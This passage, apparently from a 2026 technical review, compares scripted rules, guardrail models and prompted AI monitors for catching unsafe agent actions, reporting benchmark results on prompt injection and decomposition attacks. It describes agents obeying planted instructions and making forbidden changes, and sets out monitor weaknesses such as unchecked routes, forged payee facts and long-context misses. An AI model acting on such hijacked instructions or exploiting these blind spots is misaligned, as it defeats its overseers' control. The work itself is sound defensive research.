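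The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. That many false alarms would make the rules a poor basis for blocking, but they could help choose which sessions a person or an AI model should examine.

The rules did badly partly because the AgentDojo transcripts contain no approvals. Every risky action counted as unapproved, so rules that appeared to check a run's history worked as a blocklist. The results were most lopsided in banking, where the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely move money.

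Using a run's history reduced false alarms when the transcripts recorded the relevant facts. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three actions: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier from the transaction history, and in the other to an account number that appears only in an email. The team replaced the general rule on moving money with one that flags only transfers to payees missing from earlier account data. The share of harmless banking runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, and the share of attacks caught fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell in 20 of 22 sets of recordings from different models and rose in none.

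A live monitor could have acted on many of the alarms in time. In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the five general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful action, and in another 18% the first alarm came at that action. But a replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block.

The rules missed some attacks because nobody had foreseen the action. In STAC, 136 attacks ended with an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar. Rules about actions also do badly when the harm comes from the meaning of a text. R-Judge is a set of 571 labelled agent records that includes many privacy leaks and many cases of unsafe advice. The rules flagged 24% of its unsafe records and 16% of its safe ones.

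### When the facts are wrong

A correct rule produces wrong results if its inputs are wrong. Kekatos and colleagues at first used the letters "ack" to recognise acknowledgements, which counted as approvals. "Slack" contains those letters, so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this and a few similar errors raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

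Attackers can also supply false facts. The same team showed that attacker-controlled text could make an unknown payee pass as a known one. The payee rule then missed more than nine in ten of the runs it had previously flagged. They changed the rule to trust only payees from account lookups the agent itself had made, which stopped the attack they tested without reducing detection or increasing false alarms. The two versions of the rule gave identical results on transcripts without an attacker, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness.

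Kahani and colleagues' monitor relies on a separate program to label the kinds of personal data in each action, and they tested how errors in these labels affect its verdicts. When they randomly removed 10% of the labels, the monitor missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the type of attack. When they removed half, it missed up to 60%. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate made it flag up to 16% of harmless dialogues. The perfect score with accurate labels mainly confirms that the rules work as written, and the quality of the labels is likely to determine how well they work in a real company.

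### Speed, repeatability and audit

Scripted checks are fast. The data protection rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event. A fuller system reported by He and Yu took a median of 12.4 milliseconds to look up the current state of a company's cloud servers, apply the rules and record the decision. At 12.4 milliseconds each, 200 checks take about two and a half seconds, while a reviewer that needs two seconds per action would take nearly seven minutes.

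He and Yu's rules stopped 93% of 2,500 unsafe requests. A second check, which compared the agent's stated reason with the state of the servers, stopped the rest. This is weak evidence of safety, because the team generated the requests itself and ran them against simulated infrastructure.

Anyone with the same rule and the same record can reproduce a scripted check's verdict, so an auditor can rerun old decisions and find out exactly which rule blocked an action. Kekatos and colleagues ran the STAC transcripts through four monitoring programs, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all four flagged the same 347 attacks. When He and Yu reran the decisions on 7,500 approved actions from the log, they reproduced every one.

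Arguments have no effect on a fixed rule. In Kahani and colleagues' system, only the application's own opt-in mechanism can record consent, so a user's message saying "I already consented yesterday" doesn't count, though a language model might accept it. As the payee attack shows, this protection works only when the facts the rule checks come from a trustworthy source.

### Actions that never reach a rule

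Ferrando's first condition, that every action with an effect passes through the check, is hard to meet. Toyoda and colleagues analysed which of guardscope's 15 routes each of their eight arrangements would check. A basic gateway between an agent and its remote tools checks one route, a permission system inside the agent's software checks five, and a monitor in the core of the operating system could check at least 13. Every arrangement outside the core misses the same five routes, which include background processes and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler, so combining those arrangements would still miss them. Most of the products that the team classified use the arrangements with narrower coverage.

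The team then ran 15 test actions, covering four of the routes, against real products. With a permission system and a gateway together, eight actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, a product that works in the operating system's core, also missed eight, including all seven tool calls, although a monitor in that position could in principle have checked them. A monitor's position therefore sets only an upper limit on its coverage. These tests also show only whether an action reached a rule, not whether the rule would have given the right verdict.

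Closing a route can be simpler than checking it. In one setup, a network block stopped two direct connections that would have bypassed the gateway.

### Rules written by a language model

Few companies could write a separate policy for every request a user might make. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on hand-written policies being correct and complete. One response is to have a language model write the policies. GuardAgent, for example, turns a written safety request into code that checks another agent's actions.

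Wang and colleagues tried this with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. They gave it a tenth of their risky coding cases as examples, and its rules flagged 87% of the rest. For the household robot, its rules caught 71% of the hazards. Its rules for self-driving cars, written without example cases, prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, whereas hand-written rules had prevented them in all eight.

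Progent uses a model to write a new policy for each task. The model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. On AgentDojo, this first version alone cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 2.5%.

However, many tasks need more permissions later. In the to-do list example, the agent learns that it must post to Slack only after it has opened the email. The model therefore proposes policy updates as the agent works, but by then it may also be reading planted instructions. So Shi and colleagues pass each update to a solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic. If *A*(*P*) is the set of actions allowed by the old policy and *A*(*P*′) the set allowed by the new one, the solver checks whether *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the update adds no permissions. If so, the update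 takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, as 6% of updates did on AgentDojo.

With updates included, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo. On ASB, a second set of prompt injection tests, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers assumed a careless user who approves every request for more permissions, so the low rates reflect the policies the model wrote, not refusals by the user.

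The solver guarantees only that permissions never grow without approval. It can't check whether the first policy was already too broad, and approval may be a weak safeguard if people accept nearly every request, as Claude Code's users do. A practical advantage of a model-written rule over having a model judge every action afresh is that the rule is fixed, so a team can read it and test it on old transcripts before it blocks anything.

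## Guardrail models: results on labelled test sets

A guardrail model learns from examples, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions in advance. This helps most when the harm depends on what a text means. On R-Judge, Kekatos and colleagues' general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records, while the 4-billion-parameter model in *AgentDoG 1.5* flagged 94%. Judging by its published scores, the model also flagged about 10% of the safe records. Guardrail models do much worse on some other test sets, mostly where the harm differs from what their developers trained them to find.

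### How developers make a guardrail model

Developers start with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm the model should recognise. AgentDoG 1.5's taxonomy classifies risks by where they came from (15 sources, such as a malicious instruction in a tool's output), how the agent failed (21 ways, such as using more access than it was given), and what damage followed (11 kinds, such as a privacy leak or a financial loss).

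The model then needs labelled examples, and because real unsafe sessions are rare, other language models write most of these examples. The AgentDoG team's software picks one entry from each part of the taxonomy and a set of tools, and a model plans a task around them. The software turns the plan into a full session in which the agent either acts unsafely or handles the risk properly. Ordinary code checks the format, a model checks that the behaviour matches the label, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 writes an explanation of each verdict.

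The team kept only about 1,000 of these examples. They used a small set of target cases to calculate which change to the model's parameters would make correct verdicts more likely, then chose the examples that pushed the parameters furthest in that direction.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a specific task. The general model Qwen3.5-4B caught 21% of the unsafe transcripts in ATBench, a test set of 1,000 agent transcripts. AgentDoG 1.5, a fine-tuned version of the same model, caught 80%.

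Fine-tuning can also make a model flag too many safe examples as unsafe. After Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on 3,000 examples, it classified 91% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69% of safe ones. They then used reinforcement learning, giving half a point for a correct verdict and another half for also naming the right type of risk. The training gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, had the lower accuracy. Afterwards, StepGuard classified 86% of unsafe examples and 78% of safe ones correctly. With StepGuard checking its actions, an agent completed 91% of its ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 85% when StepGuard was trained without the extra weighting. The weighting raised the share of successful attacks only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

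The finished model usually writes a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". Its probabilities for the two words can also provide a score:

*s* = *P*(unsafe) / (*P*(unsafe) + *P*(safe))

The monitor raises an alarm when *s* reaches a threshold. Accepting the more probable word is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5, but a developer can choose another threshold without retraining the model. Some systems, such as the one in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), take the score from a model's internal activity instead.

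### From chat messages to agent actions

The first widely known guardrail models checked conversations. *Llama Guard* (2023), from Meta, introduced a language model that classifies users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and lists the categories that a message violates. Developers can replace the set of categories without retraining the model.

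The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba developed Qwen3Guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it has a third verdict, "controversial", because organisations differ in what they tolerate. One variant judges a finished message, and another checks a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it, so the software can stop a harmful reply partway. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, lists versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

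These models look for harmful content, such as instructions for violence or crime. An agent that deletes a colleague's code branch produces no such content. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of guardrails that receive their policy at run time, notes that a fixed taxonomy largely determines what earlier models can recognise.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) was an early attempt to check agents' actions against written policies. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes it as turning policy documents into a network of rules with probabilities. For each action, it retrieves similar past checks from memory, plans how to establish the relevant facts, and uses tools to decide whether each condition holds. It therefore combines scripted rules with a language model's judgement. ShieldAgent-THU, which appears in several comparisons, is a separate guardrail model with 7 billion parameters.

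Several teams have since trained guardrail models directly on agent records. *AgentDoG* (2026), the predecessor of AgentDoG 1.5, reads whole transcripts and comes in sizes from 4 to 8 billion parameters. TS-Guard, the 7-billion-parameter model from *ToolSafe*, rates each tool call before it runs, and StepGuard can do both. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels complete computer-use sessions, because the safety of an action may depend on which files the agent read earlier or what it sent over the network later.

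### A comparison on the same transcripts

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Oxford, ran prompted AI monitors and guardrail models on the same set of about 6,200 transcripts. The transcripts cover two kinds of attack.

In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless one by one. The benchmark has 582 harmful transcripts of this kind, 583 harmless counterparts, and another 582 harmful ones with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. In the prompt injection transcripts, the agent reads an instruction planted in a tool's output. It obeys in 1,881 transcripts, and in 947 it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. The remaining 1,644 are copies of decomposition attacks in which the agent refuses partway. The researchers took the attacks from published datasets and used one model, Google's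 Gemma 4 26B, to generate the agent's messages and most of the tool results.

The study tested three guardrail setups: Llama Guard 4 with its own categories, Llama Guard 4 with a policy list written for the benchmark, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It also tested 14 designs for prompted monitors, which give numerical suspicion scores. The software converts these scores to a common scale from 1 to 10. The designs varied in how much of the conversation the monitor read, which messages it scored, whether it reasoned at length, and whether it judged the apparent purpose of the conversation or the agent's latest action. One design first picked out suspicious quotations and then scored them.

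The table shows selected results. The ranking score (AUC) is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. "Caught" is the share of harmful transcripts flagged when the monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless ones. "In time" counts only those where the first alarm falls between the agent's first clearly harmful step and the tool call that completes the attack. The decomposition figures exclude transcripts with mixed-in requests.

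| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Caught | In time | Injection: AUC | Caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.913 | 83.4% | 41.6% | 0.803 | 49.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's policy | 0.928 | 89.5% | 45.9% | 0.802 | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.897 | 69.3% | 26.8% | 0.634 | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4, reads only the latest agent message | 0.909 | 80.7% | 35.0% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
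| Gemma 4, reads everything, judges purpose | 0.961 | 97.5% | 15.4% | 0.521 | no usable threshold | – |
| Gemma 4, reads everything, judges latest action | 0.953 | 95.3% | 45.7% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, reads everything, judges latest action | 0.942 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 0.919 | 72.9% | 58.5% |

The guardrail models did fairly well on decomposition attacks, where the pieces eventually add up to something the models' categories cover, such as fraud. Gemma missed 19% of these attacks when given one message at a time, but under 5% when given the whole conversation.

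On prompt injection, Llama Guard 4 missed about half of the attacks and Qwen3Guard missed three quarters. The researchers attribute this to the models' categories, none of which describes an assistant acting on an instruction that its user never gave. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's policy made almost no difference. The guardrail models accept only alternating user and assistant turns, so the researchers had to merge tool outputs into the user's turns. Keeping each message separate didn't improve the results, so the transcript format wasn't the cause.

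Model size doesn't explain the difference either. Qwen3.5 4B, a general model a third the size of Llama Guard 4, caught 73% of the injections when told to judge the agent's latest action. But general models can make the same mistake as the guardrail models. When Gemma judged the purpose of the whole conversation, it gave its highest score to 63% of the harmless transcripts that contained an injection, because the planted instruction is there whether or not the agent obeys it.

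The low "in time" figures for decomposition come mostly from early alarms. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data at message 68. An alarm about the draft would count as too early. Of the 21 early alarms from prompted monitors that the researchers examined, 18 concerned such preparation and only one was plainly mistaken. Many operators would want those alarms, so the timing score probably understates how useful the monitors are.

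When the agent refused at the first clearly harmful step, the guardrail setups still flagged 30% to 36% of the transcripts. They always flagged something earlier in the conversation, never the refusal itself. Gemma, when judging actions, flagged 47% of these transcripts.

Longer reasoning made the output of four prompt designs 38 to 113 times as long but had little effect on AUC. It raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 with Gemma and lowered it by 0.004 to 0.024 with another model, Qwen3.6 27B.

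A 10% false positive rate is high for a monitor in daily use. If one transcript in 1,000 contained a successful injection, only about one in 200 of Llama Guard 4's alarms at that setting would be real. Most of the monitors had a usable threshold at 10%, but at 2%, five of the six main combinations of Gemma design and attack type had no usable threshold.

### Guardrail models trained on agent records

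The Oxford researchers ran their experiments before recent agent guardrails were available. Two other 2026 evaluations compare these guardrails with chat guardrails and general models, though each team was also testing its own model.

*AgentDoG 1.5* reports results on ATBench that show chat guardrails can transfer badly to agent transcripts. Qwen3Guard caught 0.4% of the unsafe transcripts and Llama Guard 4 caught 31%. The main 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG 1.5 model caught 80% and classified 72.4% of all transcripts correctly, close to GPT-5.4's 73.7%. A variant also trained to diagnose risks classified 78.4% correctly. Both versions still have high error rates for a monitor that blocks actions. The published figures imply that the main version flagged about 35% of safe transcripts and the variant about 19%.

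AgentDoG 1.5 also includes another version of the 4-billion-parameter model, trained to diagnose what went wrong. It correctly identified the source of the risk in 75% of unsafe transcripts and the kind of harm in 63%, but the way the agent failed in only 28%. GPT-5.4 scored 34%, 30% and 14% on the same three labels. An investigator could use these labels to sort alarms, but would still need to read the transcript to find out what the agent did wrong.

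Zheng and colleagues' evaluation shows that older agent guardrails tend to err strongly in one direction:

| Model | Safe examples judged safe | Unsafe examples judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, first version, 4B | 26.5% | 98.8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU, 7B | 42.3% | 96.4% |
| TS-Guard, 7B | 94.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 98.9% | 22.2% |

The first AgentDoG would wrongly block almost three quarters of the safe examples. It was trained to judge finished transcripts, and this carried over poorly to single actions. TS-Guard would wrongly block far less often, but at its 5.6% false positive rate, a session of 20 harmless actions would still have a 68% chance of at least one false block if errors were independent.

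Chat guardrails can outperform a guardrail model trained for agents when users ask for something harmful. On TS-Bench-Harm, which contains tool calls from such tasks, three chat guardrails judged 80% to 82% of the calls correctly, compared with 74% for StepGuard and 69% for GPT-5.4. On TS-Bench-Dojo, which uses AgentDojo's planted instructions, StepGuard judged 96% correctly, while Qwen3Guard caught essentially none of the unsafe calls. A company worried about both harmful users and hijacked agents may therefore need two guardrail models, or one guardrail model and a prompted monitor.

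Zheng and colleagues also let StepGuard check a working agent's actions. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a second set of tasks with planted instructions, it cut the average share of successful attacks by 77%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which tests agents with harmful requests, StepGuard reduced the harm score from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell much more, from 71% to 53%.

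### New risks, tools and languages

A guardrail model can learn to recognise sources of risk it wasn't trained on. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of StepGuard on only two sources, malicious requests from users and instructions planted in what the agent reads. It classified 75% of transcripts correctly on six other sources, compared with 77% for a version trained on all eight and 50% for the untrained model. But all eight sources came from one taxonomy, and the transcripts were generated in one style, so this is weaker evidence that a model would recognise risks nobody has listed.

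Guardrail models can struggle with new software even when the risk is familiar, because agent products record their actions in different formats. AgentDoG 1.5 reached 80% accuracy on transcripts in the style of OpenAI's Codex and 84% on transcripts in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, but only after extra training on both formats. *UniGuard* (2026) tries to prepare a model for such changes by training it on examples written in the formats of several agent frameworks. In one format, a single agent follows a series of steps, and in another, a manager delegates to other agents and a reviewer checks their work.

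There is less evidence about how guardrail models perform across languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports leading results on English, Chinese and multilingual tests, but these tests cover prompts and replies, not agents' actions. A model that detects a threat in an Arabic message may still fail to detect that an agent has obeyed an Arabic instruction hidden in a document.

### Why test scores don't give the miss rate in use

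A labelled test set can show whether one model ranks known harms better than another, but it cannot give the miss rate on a company's own agents, because the test set's designers chose which harms to include. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* acknowledges that no list of harms is complete and that its scores probably overestimate safety in practice.

Generated data adds to this problem. The training examples for AgentDoG 1.5 and the transcripts in ATBench come from closely related software and share a taxonomy, so the model's score on ATBench may partly reflect recognition of a familiar style. StepGuard's training data also follows ATBench's method of choosing tools and risks. Both models score well on R-Judge, which other researchers made, but it is an easier test, and several general models exceed 90% on it.

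The ranking of models can depend on the test setup. GPT-5.4 scored 73.7% on ATBench in the AgentDoG team's evaluation and 65.9% in Zheng and colleagues'. Llama Guard 3 scored 61% on R-Judge in the first evaluation and 48% in the second. Different prompts could explain the gaps. They are larger than many of the leads developers report for their own models, so a lead of a few points is a poor reason to choose one guardrail model over another.

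To estimate the miss rate in use, a company has to label a random sample of the actions that the guardrail model allowed. The false positive rate is easier to estimate because nearly all of an agent's ordinary actions are harmless. The company can get a reasonable estimate by running the model on a few thousand of them and quickly checking the ones it flags.

### Speed, cost and repeatability

The best argument for guardrail models is that they can check every action with little compute. In the Oxford comparison, each guardrail verdict took one call with at most 16 tokens of output. The locally run prompted monitors produced five answers per verdict, and their main designs allowed up to 200 tokens per answer.

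This speed advantage shrinks if the guardrail model writes an explanation before its verdict. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports that Llama Guard 3 wrote three or four tokens per decision, which takes about a tenth of a second at the published speeds. The 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG 1.5 model began writing within about 0.3 seconds, but its analysis and verdict ran to roughly 380 to 490 tokens, which takes 8 to 10 seconds. Over a session of 200 actions, Llama Guard 3 would add less than half a minute and AgentDoG 1.5 about half an hour.

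The AgentDoG team runs its model once per task, just before the agent's final reply. This check can stop a reply that leaks a secret, but not a payment the agent has already made. In 260 attempts to extract an agent's hidden instructions and similar information, 109 replies leaked something without a guardrail and 70 with AgentDoG 1.5, while Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard stopped none. On 35 other attacks, Llama Guard 3 let through 14 unsafe replies and AgentDoG 1.5 let through 15, but Llama Guard 3 took a small fraction of the time.

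Guardrail models are also small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. The Oxford researchers ran each of theirs on a single graphics processor. A hospital or bank could check transcripts without sending them to another company, and a supplier could not change the model without notice. If the model's parameters are fixed and it always chooses the most probable word, it should give nearly the same verdict on the same transcript each time. A team can therefore measure its error rates once and expect them to hold until the agent's work changes.

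A model can give consistent verdicts that are still wrong, though. Im had a general-purpose model judge 2,160 customer service sessions twice. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of sessions. A guardrail model can likewise miss the same attack every time. It makes a good first filter for harms that its categories cover, with a slower reviewer checking its alarms. But if the categories don't cover a harm, as with Qwen3Guard and prompt injection, the reviewer would never see most of the attacks.

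## General-purpose AI models as monitors: controlled experiments

When a guardrail model's categories don't cover a harm, a developer can describe that harm to a general-purpose model in a sentence. This makes prompted AI monitors quick to build, but their accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and the evidence provided with it.

### Building a monitor from a prompt

A simple monitor for the branch deletion might use this prompt:

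```
You check the actions of a coding agent.
An action is harmful if it deletes or overwrites anything
that the user did not clearly ask to delete.
You will see the user's messages, the agent's earlier
actions and their results, and its latest action.
Judge only the latest action.
Give your reasons in two sentences, then a score
from 1 (clearly fine) to 10 (clearly harmful).
```

The developer also decides which part of the transcript to paste below the instructions and how often to ask for a score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls these the monitor's view and its cadence. Some monitors score only the agent's messages, while others also score the user's messages and the tool results. Scoring the user's messages can allow the monitor to raise an alarm when the user makes a request, before the agent acts on it.

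A prompted monitor does not remember earlier calls. The software that calls it can supply this memory by including the whole history in the prompt, passing on a summary or the monitor's earlier notes, or counting past verdicts in ordinary code.

The developer picks the threshold score that triggers an alarm. A model may give the same action a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, so the Oxford researchers behind the benchmark averaged five scores from each model they ran themselves. Averaging also allows finer thresholds, since the average of five whole numbers moves in steps of 0.2. The developer should set the threshold on different transcripts from those used to test the monitor. When the researchers did this, the share of decomposition attacks that their Gemma monitors caught in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

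### What the instructions ask for

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one example of misbehaviour and one acceptable response. Most of the tasks involved answering questions, writing code or solving problems, rather than long sessions with tools. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

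One experiment compared a prompt that asked only for a verdict with one that also made the monitor quote its evidence. For open violations, such as insecure code, asking for quotations reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little when the monitored model had changed its answer to fit a hint in the question, perhaps because that kind of influence rarely shows in a single passage. Asking for evidence therefore seems to make monitors flag more cases without making them more accurate. Extra training on insecure code cut a small model's miss rate for that code from 59% to zero, but the trained model missed 86% of the cases where code exploited loopholes in the task.

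Telling a monitor exactly what to check can substantially improve its accuracy. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) created sessions in which an assistant tells a customer something from their record, such as their delivery address. In some sessions, the value comes from another customer's record instead. In the easiest cases, the value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address, and a 20-line program caught every leak. Nine language models averaged only 60.9% accuracy on these cases, where guessing would give 50%. Xu then added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested with and without this sentence, it raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%.

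Stronger models did not do noticeably better in this test, but nine models are too few to reveal a moderate effect. None of them was newer than the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

Instructions can't make up for missing evidence. When the leaked address looked as plausible as the right one, the monitors were about 50% accurate, even when Xu asked them to imagine how a second run would have gone. An actual second run, with a different customer's data on the server, raised accuracy to 65.8%. Adding an explicit rule for comparing the two runs raised it to 90%.

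The comparison rule also limited what the monitors detected. Monitors instructed to compare only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Those instructed to compare everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions. A narrow instruction works best for a harm that the developer can name in advance, and a company may need several monitors with narrow instructions.

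### How much of the session to show

A longer excerpt gives the monitor more context but also makes it easier to overlook something. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Arike, Moreno and colleagues found in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026) that monitors often do better when shown less. They proposed extract-and-evaluate, in which one model call picks out suspicious passages and another judges only those passages.

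The Oxford researchers adapted this method and found little difference between it and showing Gemma the whole session. On a set that included transcripts with unrelated requests mixed in, extract-and-evaluate caught 93.2% of decomposition attacks and 99.5% of prompt injections, compared with 94.3% and 99.7% for the monitor that read everything and judged the latest action. In time, it caught more of the decomposition attacks (49.5% against 43.3%) but fewer of the injections (90.0% against 94.9%), and it needed two calls per agent message instead of one. Both monitors caught clearly more attacks than the one that read only the latest message.

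Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* that real coding sessions often exceed 500,000 tokens, while benchmarks for agent monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. They found that frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, miss dangerous actions more often as transcripts get longer. The models could identify obvious planted actions if the transcript stopped immediately afterwards, so the problem was noticing them among everything else. Reminding the models after every tool call to look for malicious actions helped with obvious attacks, but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens of other work on either side. These results favour checking actions soon after they happen over a single review of a very long session.

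The effect of session length on accuracy varies by model. In Xu's experiments, with sessions of 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy in longer sessions, while the other five stayed level or improved. An average across models would not show this difference, so a developer needs to test its chosen monitor on sessions as long as those its own agents produce.

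Summaries can reduce how much a monitor has to read. For agents that operate a computer, Anthropic's safeguards team has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise those summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes this as promising but early research. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) instead organises a long record around the agent's behaviours and the evidence for each. This generally improved monitoring, although some monitors found better evidence but interpreted the agent's decision less well.

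Shortening a record can also remove information the monitor needs. Im used a model to check a customer service agent's database changes before they were made. To save space, the software gave the checker only the latest 20 messages, cut each to 800 characters, and kept only 8 messages if the result was still too long. In one session, an order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the checker never received it. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because the status was unconfirmed. In another session, the shortened record left out the step where the customer had proved their identity. Across the whole experiment, adding checks did not reduce forbidden changes by a statistically significant amount.

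### Letting rules choose what the model examines

A monitor can also read less by examining only some of the actions. Zhang, Yang and Xu built such a system and reported on it in October 2026 in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*.

Before an action runs, ordinary code compares it with a list of rules. Some rules test a single action, and others test a sequence, like the earlier rule against uploading after reading confidential data. If a rule matches, the action waits while an auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examines it.

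The auditor receives the task description, the rules that matched and the most recent part of the session, including the agent's recorded reasoning. The software keeps the agent's own text and messages from other agents in full but shortens ordinary tool output. The auditor returns a verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the session, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

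Zhang and colleagues did not write the rules by hand. They started with one broad rule and a generic prompt, and had Sonnet 5.5 revise both over five rounds. In each round the model received examples of missed attacks and false alarms from a set of 80 sessions. The software kept a revision only if it increased

*J* = *r* − *f* − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀,

where *r* is the share of unsafe sessions flagged, *f* the share of safe sessions flagged, *C* the average number of tokens used per session, and *C*₀ that number at the start.

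The final test replayed 149 recorded sessions from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. Of these sessions, 81 were unsafe, and none of the 149 involved a task that had appeared in the tuning.

| Method | Unsafe sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged | Audits per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules and prompt before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
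| Rules and prompt after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Auditing every action caught 66 unsafe sessions, while the tuned system caught 59 and used 69% fewer tokens. The untuned system audited almost three times as many actions as the tuned one but caught only half as many unsafe sessions, so much of the improvement probably came from better instructions to the auditor. That would fit Xu's result.

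The fall in false alarms is less certain, because it is a change from 8 flagged safe sessions to 4. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 24.2% of safe sessions, partly because of its rule that three suspicious verdicts trigger an alarm. That rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm in the final test, but two correct detections and five false alarms in validation.

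Auditing every action caught ten unsafe sessions that the tuned system missed. In five of them, the rules skipped the relevant action: a software upgrade, a Python call missing from a keyword list, a final report, and two browser clicks logged only by number. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. Better rules would therefore fix only about half of these misses.

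Some of the detections were a side effect of the auditor's safety training. Anthropic's safeguards refused 15 of the tuned system's 347 audit requests, apparently because the transcripts contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as an alarm. Fourteen of the system's 59 detections came only from refusals. If refusals had not counted as alarms, the tuned system would have caught at least 55.6% of unsafe sessions, and auditing every action would have caught at least 64.2%. In one case, the refusal depended on the word "silently" in a request to take screenshots. Treating refusals as alarms is cautious, but it means the detection rate could change whenever the provider adjusts its safeguards.

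The team also simulated two systems of cooperating agents, with ten attacks on each. The auditor caught all 20 attacks with or without the rules, and the rules reduced token use by 82% in one system and 86% in the other. The harmless sessions contained no legitimate sensitive operations, and almost none of their actions triggered a rule. The reduction would probably be smaller for agents whose ordinary work includes deleting data or handling passwords.

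### Judging the conversation or the database

A transcript can read well even when the agent did something it shouldn't have. Im studied this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In one session, a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and an AI judge passes the session.

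Im compared the judge with two other methods. The first is the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, which a company would not normally have. The second is much simpler and checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

Two people labelled 120 of the sessions without seeing any of these verdicts. They found that the agent made a forbidden change in 11 sessions and did everything correctly in 55. The table shows how each method judged those sessions when the AI judges received the full transcript.

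| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct sessions failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught more forbidden changes than the older models. When given the company's policy, it caught all 11, but it also marked most of the correct sessions as failures. The policy had almost no effect on the older models' verdicts. None of the judges was significantly more accurate than the simple check at deciding whether the agent had handled the task correctly.

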